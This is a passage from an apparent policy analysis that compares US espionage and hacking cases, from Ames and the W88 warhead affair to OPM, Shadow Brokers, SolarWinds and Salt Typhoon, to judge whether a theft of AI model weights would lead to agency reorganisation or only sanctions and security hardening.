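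There is strong evidence that the Ames case led to these changes. The directive came ten weeks after the arrest, and the House Intelligence Committee (1994) reprinted it in its report on Ames. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which drafted the law, wrote in *Oversight over Intelligence Activities* (1995) that the Ames case had prompted it. But some of the ideas were older. The Senate committee had considered counterintelligence reforms in 1990, after a series of spy cases in the 1980s, and the FBI had long complained that the CIA told it too little. The Ames case gave people who already wanted these changes an argument that the CIA could hardly dispute.

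The CIA's failure probably mattered more than Russia's guilt. James Woolsey, the CIA's director, reprimanded 11 senior managers. *Congressional Report, Tuesday, November 1* (1994) records that senators found this "seriously inadequate" and accused the CIA's operations directorate of "gross negligence". Woolsey announced his resignation that December.

Early assessments of the reforms were favourable. Larry Combest, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, told Congress in May 1995 that the measures had had a positive effect (Combest (1995), in *Aldrich Ames Spy Case*), but his committee had recommended many of them. The government had also given the FBI more power over counterintelligence while a Russian spy was working there.

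### Hanssen and a reform that came first

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off over 22 years. The FBI spent several of those years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. It identified Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for a file that included a recording of Hanssen's voice and a bag with his fingerprints. Agents arrested him on 18 February 2001, and he pleaded guilty in July.

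CBS News' *Report Criticizes FBI Security* repeats a description of the Hanssen case as "possibly the worst intelligence disaster in U.S. history". The US government expelled about 50 Russian diplomats. The loss was harder to measure from the public record than in the Ames case, because Hanssen had also sold documents on nuclear war plans and electronic surveillance, and officials could not fully describe the damage without adding to it.

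The main reorganisation that people associate with Hanssen was under way before his arrest, so the arrest cannot have caused it. On 28 December 2000, about seven weeks earlier, Clinton had ordered the replacement of the centre created after Ames with a stronger office under a National Counterintelligence Executive. Officials at the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon had drawn up the plan. Hanssen's arrest may have helped the new office survive a change of president. Congress put the office into law on 27 November 2002. By then the attacks of September 2001 had led to a much larger overhaul of national security, and the president had signed the law creating the homeland security department two days before.

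Hanssen's arrest clearly led to a review of the FBI's own security. At the urging of the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, the attorney general asked William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, to lead it, according to the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs' *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002). The pressure for the review therefore came at least partly from inside the agency that had failed. Webster presented the results to senators in April 2002 (Webster, *Reforming the FBI in the 21st Century*, 2002). His commission recommended more lie-detector tests and tighter limits on access to secret information. The FBI said the weaknesses were so severe that it had begun making changes before the review ended.

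These measures hardened security, but the response to the September 2001 attacks soon weakened one of them. Hanssen had taken much of his material from the FBI's electronic case files. Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002) reports that senior officials often lifted the limits on access to those files after the attacks, because the limits were apparently slowing the investigation. They did so essentially without consulting the branch responsible for security. After a theft, AI developers might also be tempted to loosen the restrictions that protect the weights, since these slow down research.

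The new counterintelligence office disappointed many people. In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction found that American counterintelligence was fragmented and only marginally effective. The office could write national strategies, but it had little power over what the FBI, CIA and Pentagon did. Its weakness is roughly what one would expect from Zegart's account of bargaining between agencies.

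### A nuclear security agency without an agreed loss

The creation of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the clearest case of a suspected foreign theft leading quickly to a new agency. China's tests of small nuclear warheads between 1992 and 1996 made American analysts suspicious. In 1995 a stranger gave the CIA a secret Chinese document, dated 1988, with design information on the W88, the most advanced warhead on American submarines. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox later revealed that Chinese intelligence had directed this informant. Why China would expose its own success is still unclear. The Congressional Research Service's chronology of the affair, *China*, lists possible motives, including making China's nuclear deterrent look stronger and setting off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States.

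Officials kept the matter secret for more than three years and responded by tightening security. In February 1998 President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy, which owned the weapons laboratories, to strengthen counterintelligence. The department set up a new internal office and raised its counterintelligence budget from $7.6 million to $15.6 million in a year. But it did not send the laboratories a plan for carrying out the order until March 1999.

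The press first reported the suspected leak in January 1999, and Congress responded with dozens of hearings over the following months. In a declassified report published on 25 May, the Cox committee said that China had stolen information on seven American warheads and now had design information on thermonuclear weapons "on a par with our own". In June the House voted 428 to 0 for an amendment based on many of the committee's recommendations.

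The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (April 1999) stated without qualification that China had obtained classified information about American nuclear weapons by espionage. China denied it. The main American parties did not seriously dispute China's role, but they disagreed about who had leaked the information and how much harm it had done.

The official assessment of the harm was much more cautious than the Cox committee's. The CIA found that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's development of future weapons by helping it avoid less promising designs. It also found that China had learned from publications, conferences, foreign scientists, press leaks and its own research, and that the relative contribution of each "cannot be determined". China's collection effort had not yet led to any apparent modernisation of its deployed missiles. Clinton pointed out that China had fewer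 than two dozen long-range nuclear weapons, compared with America's 6,000.

Neither figure measured what China had gained from the theft, since the size of an arsenal is a poor guide to the quality of the next warhead, and a list of seven stolen designs is little evidence of whether China could build any of them. In June the Carnegie Endowment (1999) complained that the damage assessment had been "lost in the political firestorm". Congress then created a new agency without settling what China had gained, which suggests that a reorganisation does not strictly require a measurable loss.

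Congress nearly left the Department of Energy's structure unchanged. In May, three senators drafted an amendment to create a separate agency within the department. Senate leaders removed the amendment on 27 May, after Energy Secretary Bill Richardson threatened to recommend a veto. He argued that a new "fiefdom" would undermine his authority. The American Institute of Physics reported that a review led by former senator Warren Rudman changed the debate.

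Rudman's panel, part of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reported on 15 June. It rejected both the most dramatic and the most reassuring claims about the damage, and concentrated on the department. The board's *Reorganization* called lasting security reform "simply unworkable" within the department's current structure and culture. It used Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, to illustrate the problem. Sandia answered to a local office of about 55 federal employees, which answered to a field office of about 1,300, while several more offices in Washington oversaw parts of Sandia's work. By comparison, the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, managed more than 1,000 contracts with about 250 contract officers.

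Richardson accepted a semi-independent agency on 7 July, 22 days after the panel reported. Two weeks later the Senate voted 96 to 1 for a version of the plan. Clinton signed the final law on 5 October, though he called the reorganisation its "most troubling" part. The NNSA opened on 1 March 2000.

Public disclosure seems to have made a difference. Officials had known about the suspected theft since 1995 and had tightened security without moving authority away from the energy secretary. Congress moved that authority within nine months of the first press reports. But the department's long record of failure may have been the main cause, with the theft mostly giving Congress an occasion to act. A task force had drawn up a list of security reforms in December 1990, and the next administration did not carry it through, according to Government Executive's *President's panel blasts DOE 'insolence'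 on security* (1999). Republicans in Congress also had political reasons to attack Clinton's policy towards China. The theft and the department's failures probably both mattered, since earlier criticism of the department had not led to a reorganisation.

The case resembles a theft from an AI developer in that outside organisations ran the laboratories under contract, with the University of California in charge of Los Alamos. But a federal department owned the laboratories and had plainly neglected their security, so Congress knew what to reorganise. No federal department owns OpenAI or Anthropic. After a theft from either company, legislators could blame the company, which would favour new security rules, or the government for having nobody in charge, which would favour a new agency.

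### Wen Ho Lee

The search for the source of the leak went badly. The FBI focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos, and the laboratory dismissed him on 8 March 1999. In December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information for copying large computer files onto an unsecured system and portable tapes, but they never charged him with espionage. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement.

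The case against Lee weakened in August 2000, when a leading weapons expert testified that 99% of the information was publicly available. An FBI agent also admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee. On 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge apologised for the way the government had held him. By then the investigation into China's source had moved towards the Pentagon and its contractors. An internal Justice Department review found that the FBI had spent "years investigating the wrong crime".

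None of this undid the reorganisation. Clinton had signed the law two months before Lee's indictment and almost a year before his release. A government can therefore restructure an agency because of a suspicion about one person that later proves unsupported, so long as the finding about the foreign state holds. Members of Congress and civil rights groups also accused investigators of racial profiling, an objection that the judge in Linwei Ding's case echoed 25 years later.

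### Whether the new nuclear agency worked

The administration resisted the new structure from the start. When Clinton signed the law, he told Richardson to perform the duties of the NNSA's head until further notice. Richardson's plan then gave some officials posts in both the department and the agency. A House panel concluded that this would violate key provisions of the law, though one of its members dissented. The NNSA got its own head in June 2000, when the Senate unanimously confirmed John Gordon, an Air Force general.

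Later reviews of the NNSA were mixed. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, a Tennessee plant that stores weapons-grade uranium, and reached the storage building. Two years later Augustine and Mies (2014), in *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, told senators that the "NNSA experiment" had failed. They blamed a structure that blurred responsibilities, but considered the basic problems "cultural more than organizational". Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 31* reported that the agency's new head, Frank Klotz, said he "categorically rejects" that verdict and pointed to its work on maintaining the nuclear stockpile and preventing proliferation.

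The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) found that management had improved since 2014 but that the progress was fragile, and it advised against another restructuring. Most of this argument concerned budgets, schedules and responsibilities. It does not show whether the reform achieved its purpose of making the laboratories harder for foreign spies to penetrate after 2000, which only foreign intelligence services could judge with much confidence.

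### The theft of federal personnel files

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, announced on 4 June 2015 that intruders had reached the data of about 4.2 million current and former employees. It then disclosed a worse theft, from the files used to decide who may handle secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, the second theft affected 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million had applied for background checks, and most of the rest were their spouses and partners. The hackers got in with a contractor's login details, and a government system that screens internet traffic helped to detect them.

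American officials privately had little doubt that China was responsible for the OPM breach, but Admiral Michael Rogers, the head of the NSA, publicly declined to say who had done it. A day later James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect". Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach* reported that he was the first official to do so and that he stopped short of directly blaming the Chinese government. The administration then decided against a formal accusation, partly because releasing the evidence would have revealed how American intelligence had obtained it. Attorney General William Barr openly blamed China in February 2020, more than four years later.

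Officials also regarded the operation as legitimate espionage. SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, a reprinted Washington Post story, quotes Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, saying he would have done the same "in a heartbeat". The United States treated the theft of company secrets for commercial gain as a crime and the theft of government secrets as ordinary spying. A theft of model weights would fit both descriptions if a foreign intelligence service copied a private company's product for its own hackers to use. Washington might be more willing to accuse the foreign state than it was in 2015, but that state could reply that all intelligence services do the same.

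The number of people affected was precise, and nobody seriously disputed it. Like the count of exchanges in the distillation campaigns, it measured how many records the thief had obtained, not what China did with them. Applicants had described their debts, health and foreign contacts, which could help a foreign service find and recruit them. The files could also help expose officers working under cover. The government agreed to pay a contractor up to $133 million to protect victims from identity theft, a cost that can be checked but had little to do with the espionage.

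Millions of people had a personal reason to worry, and politicians from both parties were angry, mostly with OPM. Its director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned in July. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) called the breach preventable and said that OPM's leaders had failed to act on repeated warnings from their inspector general. The Washington Times (2015) reported in early August that the administration had decided to retaliate against China but had not chosen how. The administration does not appear to have announced any penalty for the OPM theft. In September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, but the agreement did not cover espionage of this kind.

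### From a stolen database to a new Pentagon agency

In January 2016, seven months after the disclosure, the administration announced a National Background Investigations Bureau. It would replace the existing investigative service but remain part of OPM, while the Pentagon would build and protect the bureau's computer systems. Tony Scott, the government's chief information officer, told Congress that the review behind the plan had covered both securing the data and improving the investigations (Scott (2016)). At the same hearing, members of both parties objected that the plan did not address the most basic problems, according to *Lawmakers Worry New Security Clearance Entity Will Be 'Another Disaster'* (Katz (2016)).

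The theft clearly influenced this first step, especially the transfer of the computer systems. But the government was already reviewing background checks because of two failures in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor with a security clearance, leaked NSA documents and another cleared contractor killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Some reform would probably have happened without the theft, though perhaps not a new bureau.

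The link between the theft and the second step is much weaker. The new bureau soon fell behind, and Defense One (2019) reported that its backlog passed 725,000 investigations in early 2018. By then Congress had told the Pentagon to take back the checks on its own staff and contractors, about 70% of the total. An executive order in April 2019 transferred the rest. OPM (2019) announced on 1 October that the move was complete, and the bureau became part of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Officials quoted in *DoD Takes Over Troubled Background Check Agency and Its Backlog* (2019) presented the transfer as a simple procedure to improve efficiency. It also partly reversed a 2005 decision under which the Pentagon had handed most of this work to OPM.

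The theft therefore helped to produce one reorganisation, whose poor performance helped to produce another. The government never needed to accuse China formally, because it was fixing its own agency and the thief's identity made little difference to that. The Pentagon eventually cut the backlog, but it has been slower to fix the weakness the hackers had exploited. In June 2024 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the successor agency had still not fully implemented privacy controls on its background-check systems and had no process to ensure that it did.

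## Espionage cases that left the agencies largely as they were

The reorganisations after the Ames case, the suspected theft of warhead designs and the OPM breach each dealt with a government body that had failed to protect secrets. When foreign hackers stole from private companies, the US government mostly responded with indictments, sanctions and new security rules. It responded in much the same way to two operations that exposed government secrets directly, so private ownership of the stolen material cannot be the whole reason the agencies were left largely unchanged.

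### Fighter designs taken from defence contractors

In April 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied data on the F-35, a stealth fighter then in development. They had been in related computer systems since at least 2007, according to Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*, and had encrypted the data as they took it, so investigators could not tell exactly what they had taken. eWeek reported that they got in through several contractors' networks.

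The scale of such thefts became clearer in 2013, when *Confidential Report* (Nakashima, 2013) revealed that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had listed more than two dozen major weapons systems whose designs hackers had accessed. The board wrote of "staggering losses" (Computerworld, *US weapons system designs were reportedly viewed by Chinese hackers*) but did not accuse Beijing. *US weapons designs hacked by Chinese, report claims* (2013) reports that unnamed officials blamed Chinese hackers, while the Pentagon's spokesman denied that intrusions had eroded America's technological edge.

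Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, came closest to describing the loss when he told a Senate subcommittee in June 2013 that the theft of unclassified F-35 data would "reduce the costs and lead time of our adversaries". He did not say by how much. Only half a dozen senators attended, according to Breaking Defense (2013). China's J-31 fighter, which looks much like the F-35, had flown the previous year, but a production version was not shown publicly until November 2024. A country that steals aircraft drawings still has to develop engines and test the aircraft, so it would probably benefit much later than one that steals model weights.

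The Pentagon concentrated on its suppliers. East Idaho News' *Defense Official Calls F-35 Plans Compromised by Cyber-Theft a 'Major Problem'* (2013) reported that Kendall promised stronger consequences for contractors who failed to protect data. In November 2013, a new rule required contractors to safeguard unclassified technical information and report breaches within 72 hours. A senator asked in 2015 why the United States had not retaliated financially, and the deputy defence secretary replied that "we have hardened our systems", according to *Chinese Man Pleads Guilty to Stealing US Military Aircraft Data* (2016). But the hardening did not reach every supplier. Fortune (2017) reported another theft of F-35 data, this time in Australia, and officials named no culprit.

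One man, Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, was sentenced in 2016 to 46 months in prison for a related operation. He told military hackers in China which files to steal from Boeing and other companies, and they took some 630,000, according to Segal. Su and his partners addressed reports on their work to the Chinese army's general staff, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. Those reports linked the theft to the Chinese state far more firmly than officials' public statements had linked the F-35 theft to it.

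Officials later credited the creation of US Cyber Command, a new military body, to the infection of classified military networks in 2008. Defence Secretary Robert Gates ordered it set up in June 2009, soon after the first F-35 reports, but the press was already describing the plan within days of those reports.

### The indictment of five Chinese officers

The 2014 case is the closest match to a state stealing technology from private firms. On 19 May the Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398, part of the Chinese army, with hacking five companies and a labour union between 2006 and 2014. The department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* alleges that one officer stole Westinghouse's designs for pipes and their supports while the company was building four nuclear power plants in China. It alleges that another took files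 on the costs, production lines and legal strategy of the solar company SolarWorld.

Attribution was unusually clear. The security firm Mandiant had publicly traced a large hacking campaign to the same unit in 2013, and the indictment named individual officers and their employer. *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (Tandon, 2014) reports that China denied the charges, summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. None of the five has stood trial. The department called the stolen information significant but published no total for the loss. There is little sign that the case alarmed many people outside the affected industries, perhaps because the victims' customers noticed nothing.

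Beyond the charges, President Obama signed an order in April 2015 allowing the Treasury to freeze the assets of foreigners who stole trade secrets by hacking. That September, he and President Xi reached an agreement on commercial theft. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) found in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* that the Treasury had not sanctioned anyone under the order by mid-October. The agreement set up regular talks between the two governments but did not change which U.S. agencies were responsible for what.

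Detected Chinese hacking of American companies fell for a time. Lawfare cites a study by the security firm FireEye of 182 break-ins by 72 Chinese groups, which found a steady decline from 2013 and a sharper one after the pledge. Because the decline began before the pledge, the pledge cannot explain all of it. Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder, partly credited his firm's report, the indictment and the threat of sanctions, according to Fortune (2016). Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, thought it more likely that the hackers had learned to hide better and that Xi had cracked down on officers who stole on their own account. They added that US officials were reporting a resurgence by 2018. The study could count only detected break-ins, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

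### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it was auctioning hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Over the following months it published many of them for free. The tools were more like model weights than the F-35 drawings were, because anyone with a copy could use them and the NSA could not switch them off.

The government has never publicly named the thief. In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017), Bruce Schneier narrowed the suspects to Russia and China. He argued that criminals would have used the tools themselves, that France and Israel would not have risked American anger by publishing them, and that Iran and North Korea probably lacked the skill to steal them. His reasoning was sensible, but it assumed that a state was behind the release, and investigators were considering other possibilities. Fortune (2016) carried a Reuters report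 that they were focusing on a theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. More than a year later, investigators still did not know whether a hack, an insider or both were responsible, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*.

Two weeks after the Shadow Brokers appeared, agents raided the home of Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, and found 50 terabytes of material there and in his car. He pleaded guilty to keeping defence secrets and faced nine years in prison under his plea deal, but prosecutors never accused him of giving anything to anyone. Abdollah and Tucker (2019) pointed out in *Mystery of NSA leak lingers as stolen document case winds up* that the group kept publishing after his arrest. *Ghost hackers* (2026) notes that nobody has been charged over the leak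 ten years on. Martin's hoard suggests that the size of a model's weights is little protection against a patient insider. It was about 50 times as large as a one-terabyte model, though he collected it over two decades.

The harm became obvious when other people used the tools. In May 2017, four weeks after the group published a tool for breaking into Windows computers, the WannaCry worm used it to spread around the world, forcing British hospitals to cancel operations. The NotPetya malware followed in June and temporarily shut down a huge shipping firm, according to The Hill's *Cybersecurity pros take first peek at once secretive process*. The White House later estimated NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion. Only part of that damage was due to the theft, since NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords and Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw in March. Washington blamed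 North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya but did not name whoever stole the tools.

The NSA tightened its network security and watched its employees more closely. Dark Reading (2017) reports that in November 2017 the White House published new rules on how agencies decide whether to tell software makers about flaws they discover, after calls for transparency that had grown since the leak. A bipartisan bill to put that process under the Department of Homeland Security was the closest the affair came to causing a reorganisation, but Congress did not pass it.

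The NSA did restructure itself in 2016, but it had announced the plan that February, six months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the agency undid part of the restructuring in July 2026. A former employee said the restructuring had separated software developers from the people who used their tools.

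### SolarWinds and the National Cyber Director

In December 2020 FireEye was investigating the theft of its own hacking tools when it found malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. About 18,000 customers had installed the update. The White House later said that the hackers had used it to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. These numbers do not show what Russia learned.

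President Trump's secretary of state blamed Russia, but Trump then suggested that China might be responsible. The Biden administration formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, when it imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. One senior senator called the operation virtually a declaration of war. But it had not interrupted any services that ordinary people relied on, and they had little reason to notice it.

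President Biden's main domestic response was an executive order in May 2021. It required agencies to encrypt their data and use more than a password for logins, and it ordered security standards for software that the government buys. It also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, to investigate major incidents. The board had no power to compel testimony or enforce its advice, and no agency lost authority to it, so the order counts as hardening. The order directed the board to review SolarWinds first, but the board examined a different software flaw instead and never completed a SolarWinds review.

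Congress created the office of the National Cyber Director on 1 January 2021, less than three weeks after the public learned of SolarWinds, but the proposal predated that news. It came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up in 2018. By the summer of 2020, members of Congress who served on the commission had introduced dozens of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to FCW (2020). House and Senate negotiators issued the final text on 3 December, according to FDD's *Congress Poised To Enact Unprecedented Cyber Defense Legislation* (2020). In the Congressional Record (2020) for 7 December, a supporter describes the office as "a decade in the making". Both chambers passed the bill by 11 December, two days before the SolarWinds news.

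Trump then vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, and there is no sign in the votes that SolarWinds helped supporters to override him. The Senate had passed the bill 84–13 and overrode the veto 81–13, while the House vote slipped from 335–78 to 322–87. The Hill's *Cyber czar to draw on new powers from defense bill* quoted one of the office's main backers as expecting the new director to coordinate the response to SolarWinds. But the Senate did not confirm the first director until June, after the sanctions and the executive order. The attack therefore played essentially no part in the office's creation, and the office contributed little to the initial response.

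### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese hacking group whose break-ins to American telephone networks became public in the autumn of 2024. The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board* lists at least nine large American telecommunications companies as victims. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the total at hundreds of companies of all kinds. T-Mobile largely escaped because it had spent months looking for suspicious activity. When its security chief and three colleagues found a compromised machine at a data centre in Washington state, they cut its cable.

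In November 2024, US agencies blamed the telecom hacks on hackers affiliated with the Chinese government. In January 2025, the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company that it accused of direct involvement and of strong ties to the Ministry of State Security. The hackers had collected phone records, targeted the communications of Donald Trump and JD Vance, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. Beijing could use the wiretap information to learn which of its spies the FBI was watching, but officials could hardly name them publicly. Members of a House panel called the hacks a wake-up call, according to Nextgov's *Salt Typhoon hacks ‘a wake up call’ to secure telecom services* (2025), and a letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2025) described them as potentially the most expansive breach in US history.

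The government then reversed parts of its own response. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating the hacks, along with members of the Homeland Security Department's other advisory boards. An official told the review board's members in a memo that they were "welcome to reapply", Gizmodo reported. The administration kept the order establishing the board, according to Lawfare, but does not appear to have appointed new members since. A former member said in April 2025 that no government body was adequately investigating the campaign (Livesay, 2025, *Former CSRB member calls for revival of investigation into Salt Typhoon campaign*).

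The telecommunications rules lasted only slightly longer. Days before President Biden left office, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that phone companies were legally required to secure their networks, and proposed requiring them to certify their security plans every year. Under new leadership, the commission voted 2 to 1 in November 2025 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. It argued that the ruling misread the law and that the companies had voluntarily agreed to improvements. According to Just Security, the homeland security secretary had meanwhile testified that the administration did not necessarily know how to stop the next such attack.

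Congress has remained interested through 2026, but this has not led to reorganisation. In August a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and network connections in the United States despite earlier government crackdowns. One of their networks lay on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon had used, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*. This does not prove that the carrier took part in the hacking. Experts quoted in Chinese state media said the accusations had no factual basis (Chen (2026), in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*).

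In November the public learned that the government had been warned in 2022 that weaknesses in the phone networks had created a "perilous" situation (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). The federal cyber agency had withheld the report containing the warning, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. Ignored warnings had helped to discredit the Department of Energy and OPM within months of their losses, but this one became public two years after the hacks did.

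### The two groups compared

The table compares these five cases with four that led to a reorganisation. It leaves out Fuchs, because his arrest led mainly to stricter vetting, and Hanssen, because President Clinton had ordered the main reform before Hanssen was arrested. The grades are rough judgements, especially those for alarm, which are based mostly on how politicians behaved.

| Case | Who held the secrets | Attribution | Measurable loss | Alarm | Response |
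|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gouzenko, 1946 | Canadian and British governments | Clear | No | High | Reorganisation, already planned |
| Ames, 1994 | CIA | Clear | Partly: at least ten agents executed | High | Modest reorganisation |
| Warhead secrets, 1999 | Energy Department | Clear as to the state | No: experts disagreed | High | Reorganisation |
| Personnel files, 2015 | OPM | Partial | Partly: records counted, harm unknown | High | Reorganisation |
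| Weapons designs, 2009–2013 | Mostly contractors | Partial | No | Low | Hardening, one prison term |
| Company hacking, 2014 | Private companies | Clear | No | Low | Punishment and a pledge |
| Shadow Brokers, 2016–2017 | NSA | None | Partly: damage from later attacks | High, but about the attacks | Hardening |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Agencies and companies | Clear after four months | Partly: victims counted, harm unknown | Moderate | Punishment and hardening |
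| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Phone companies | Clear | Partly: victims counted, harm unknown | Moderate | Punishment, and hardening later reversed |

Clear attribution was present in three of the four reorganisations and three of the five other cases, so it does little to distinguish the two groups. None of the nine fully meets the test of measurable loss. Alarm distinguishes the groups better, since it was high in all four reorganisations and only one of the other cases. But some of this pattern may be circular, because hearings and angry speeches are both the main evidence of alarm and an early stage of legislation.

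### Victims, owners, drafts and diplomacy

Harm to people does not seem to explain the difference consistently. It fits the Ames case, in which the Soviet Union executed agents he had betrayed, and the OPM theft, which exposed millions of people. But the suspected warhead theft led to the largest of the post-Cold War reorganisations, although nobody is known to have died because of it, and WannaCry led to no reorganisation, although it disrupted hospitals.

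Other thefts of personal data provide a better test. In February 2015, four months before the OPM announcement, the health insurer Anthem disclosed that hackers had stolen data on nearly 80 million people, more than three times as many as in the OPM case. Researchers linked both thefts to China. The OPM theft led to a new government bureau, while the main federal action against Anthem's hackers was a 2019 indictment of a Chinese national and an unnamed partner. In 2017 hackers took the records of about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. The Justice Department charged four Chinese military officers in 2020, a response Brookings called "hopelessly anemic". OPM's files differed in covering people with access to secrets, but ownership probably mattered too, since Congress and the president could rebuild OPM's investigative service but had no comparable way to rebuild a private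 insurer.

Having a government body to blame is therefore the most promising of the rival explanations. It fits the CIA, the Energy Department and OPM, but not Gouzenko, whose papers mostly exposed Canadian and British failures, or the NSA, which kept its structure after losing its own tools. Secrecy may have protected the NSA. The government did not publicly explain how the tools had got out, so Congress had no agreed account of the failure to base a reform on. Blame for the SolarWinds breach fell on a supplier and many agencies, none of which was an obvious candidate for an overhaul.

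Having a reform ready also seems to help, as Kingdon's theory predicts. People were already pressing for the main changes before the Gouzenko and Ames cases became public. SolarWinds illustrates the reverse, because Congress had already passed the leading proposal for reorganisation when the news broke. But a draft was not enough after the Shadow Brokers leak, when the bill to move the disclosure process failed. Other reforms went through without a theft to prompt them, including Cyber Command, the National Cyber Director and CISA, which Congress created in 2018 by upgrading an existing part of the Homeland Security Department after years of requests. Together these three changes probably did more to reshape American cyber defence than anything that followed a single theft.

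Relations with the accused state explain whether it is punished much better than they explain whether American agencies are reorganised. In 2018 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin reportedly blocked sanctions over Chinese hacking to protect trade talks, according to Goldsmith and Williams. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the United States had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon to preserve a trade truce. But Clinton was trying to protect relations with Moscow in 1994 and with Beijing in 1999, and both cases led to reorganisation. Moving authority from one American agency to another does not harm a foreign government, and a president who does not want to punish the thief has, if anything, more reason to show that he is fixing something at home.

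### What nine cases can support

These comparisons are suggestive at best, because with seven possible explanations (attribution, loss, alarm, victims, ownership, drafts and diplomacy), at least one could fit the nine cases by luck. Suppose that alarm really was high in five of the cases but had no connection with reorganisation. The chance that all four reorganisations would fall among those five is 5 in 126, or about 4%. If each of the seven explanations had a 4% chance of fitting that well by luck, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is about 25%.

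Even that calculation is too generous, because the cases are not a random sample. They are famous, nearly all American, and include four chosen because a reorganisation followed. Thefts that a government kept secret are missing, as are most that came to light and were quickly forgotten. The share of cases that led to reorganisation, four out of nine, therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a theft has that effect. Anyone grading the alarm also knows how each case turned out, and may be tempted to remember those that led to reorganisation as more alarming. The cases also span nearly 80 years, during which Congress, the press and the agencies all changed.

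### Which cases a theft from an AI company would resemble

A theft of weights from OpenAI or Anthropic would most resemble the 2014 company hacking, because a state would be stealing commercially valuable technology from a private firm. The theft of weapons designs and Salt Typhoon are the next closest cases, because private companies held something that national security depended on. The government responded to all three with some combination of charges, sanctions and security rules, and it later withdrew some of the rules. If these cases are the right guide, the government is much more likely to punish those responsible and tighten security than to reorganise its agencies.

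The resemblance is weaker in two respects. First, steel companies and insurers did not hold anything that a foreign service could immediately use to attack other people. The Shadow Brokers case suggests that public alarm might peak months after the theft, when somebody used the stolen model in an attack, and might then focus on the attacker. Second, AI has no established federal regulator like the FCC. Its absence could favour creating a new body, although Congress could instead give the job to the Commerce Department or CISA.

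A theft of model weights would be more likely to lead to reorganisation if a government body shared the blame. That could happen if the thief took the weights from a copy running on a federal network, or if an agency had approved the developer's security or ignored a specific warning. Each new agreement that gives the government a role in protecting frontier models makes a theft somewhat less likely to succeed, but also makes reorganisation a more plausible response if one does.

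## Survey experiments and polls on public alarm

In the past espionage cases, alarm was a better guide than clear attribution to which thefts led to reorganisation. But the evidence of alarm came mostly from politicians, who often had their own reasons to sound alarmed. Surveys measure public alarm more directly. In the most informative ones, researchers give people different versions of a story about a cyberattack and compare their reactions.

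No published experiment or poll appears to cover the theft of AI models, so the nearest evidence comes from studies that describe attacks on banks, trains and power plants. Most of these studies measure support for retaliating against the attacker, which is only a rough guide to alarm. Their results suggest that after a theft with no visible victims, most Americans would support sanctions but far fewer would want military force.

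### Deaths and stolen money

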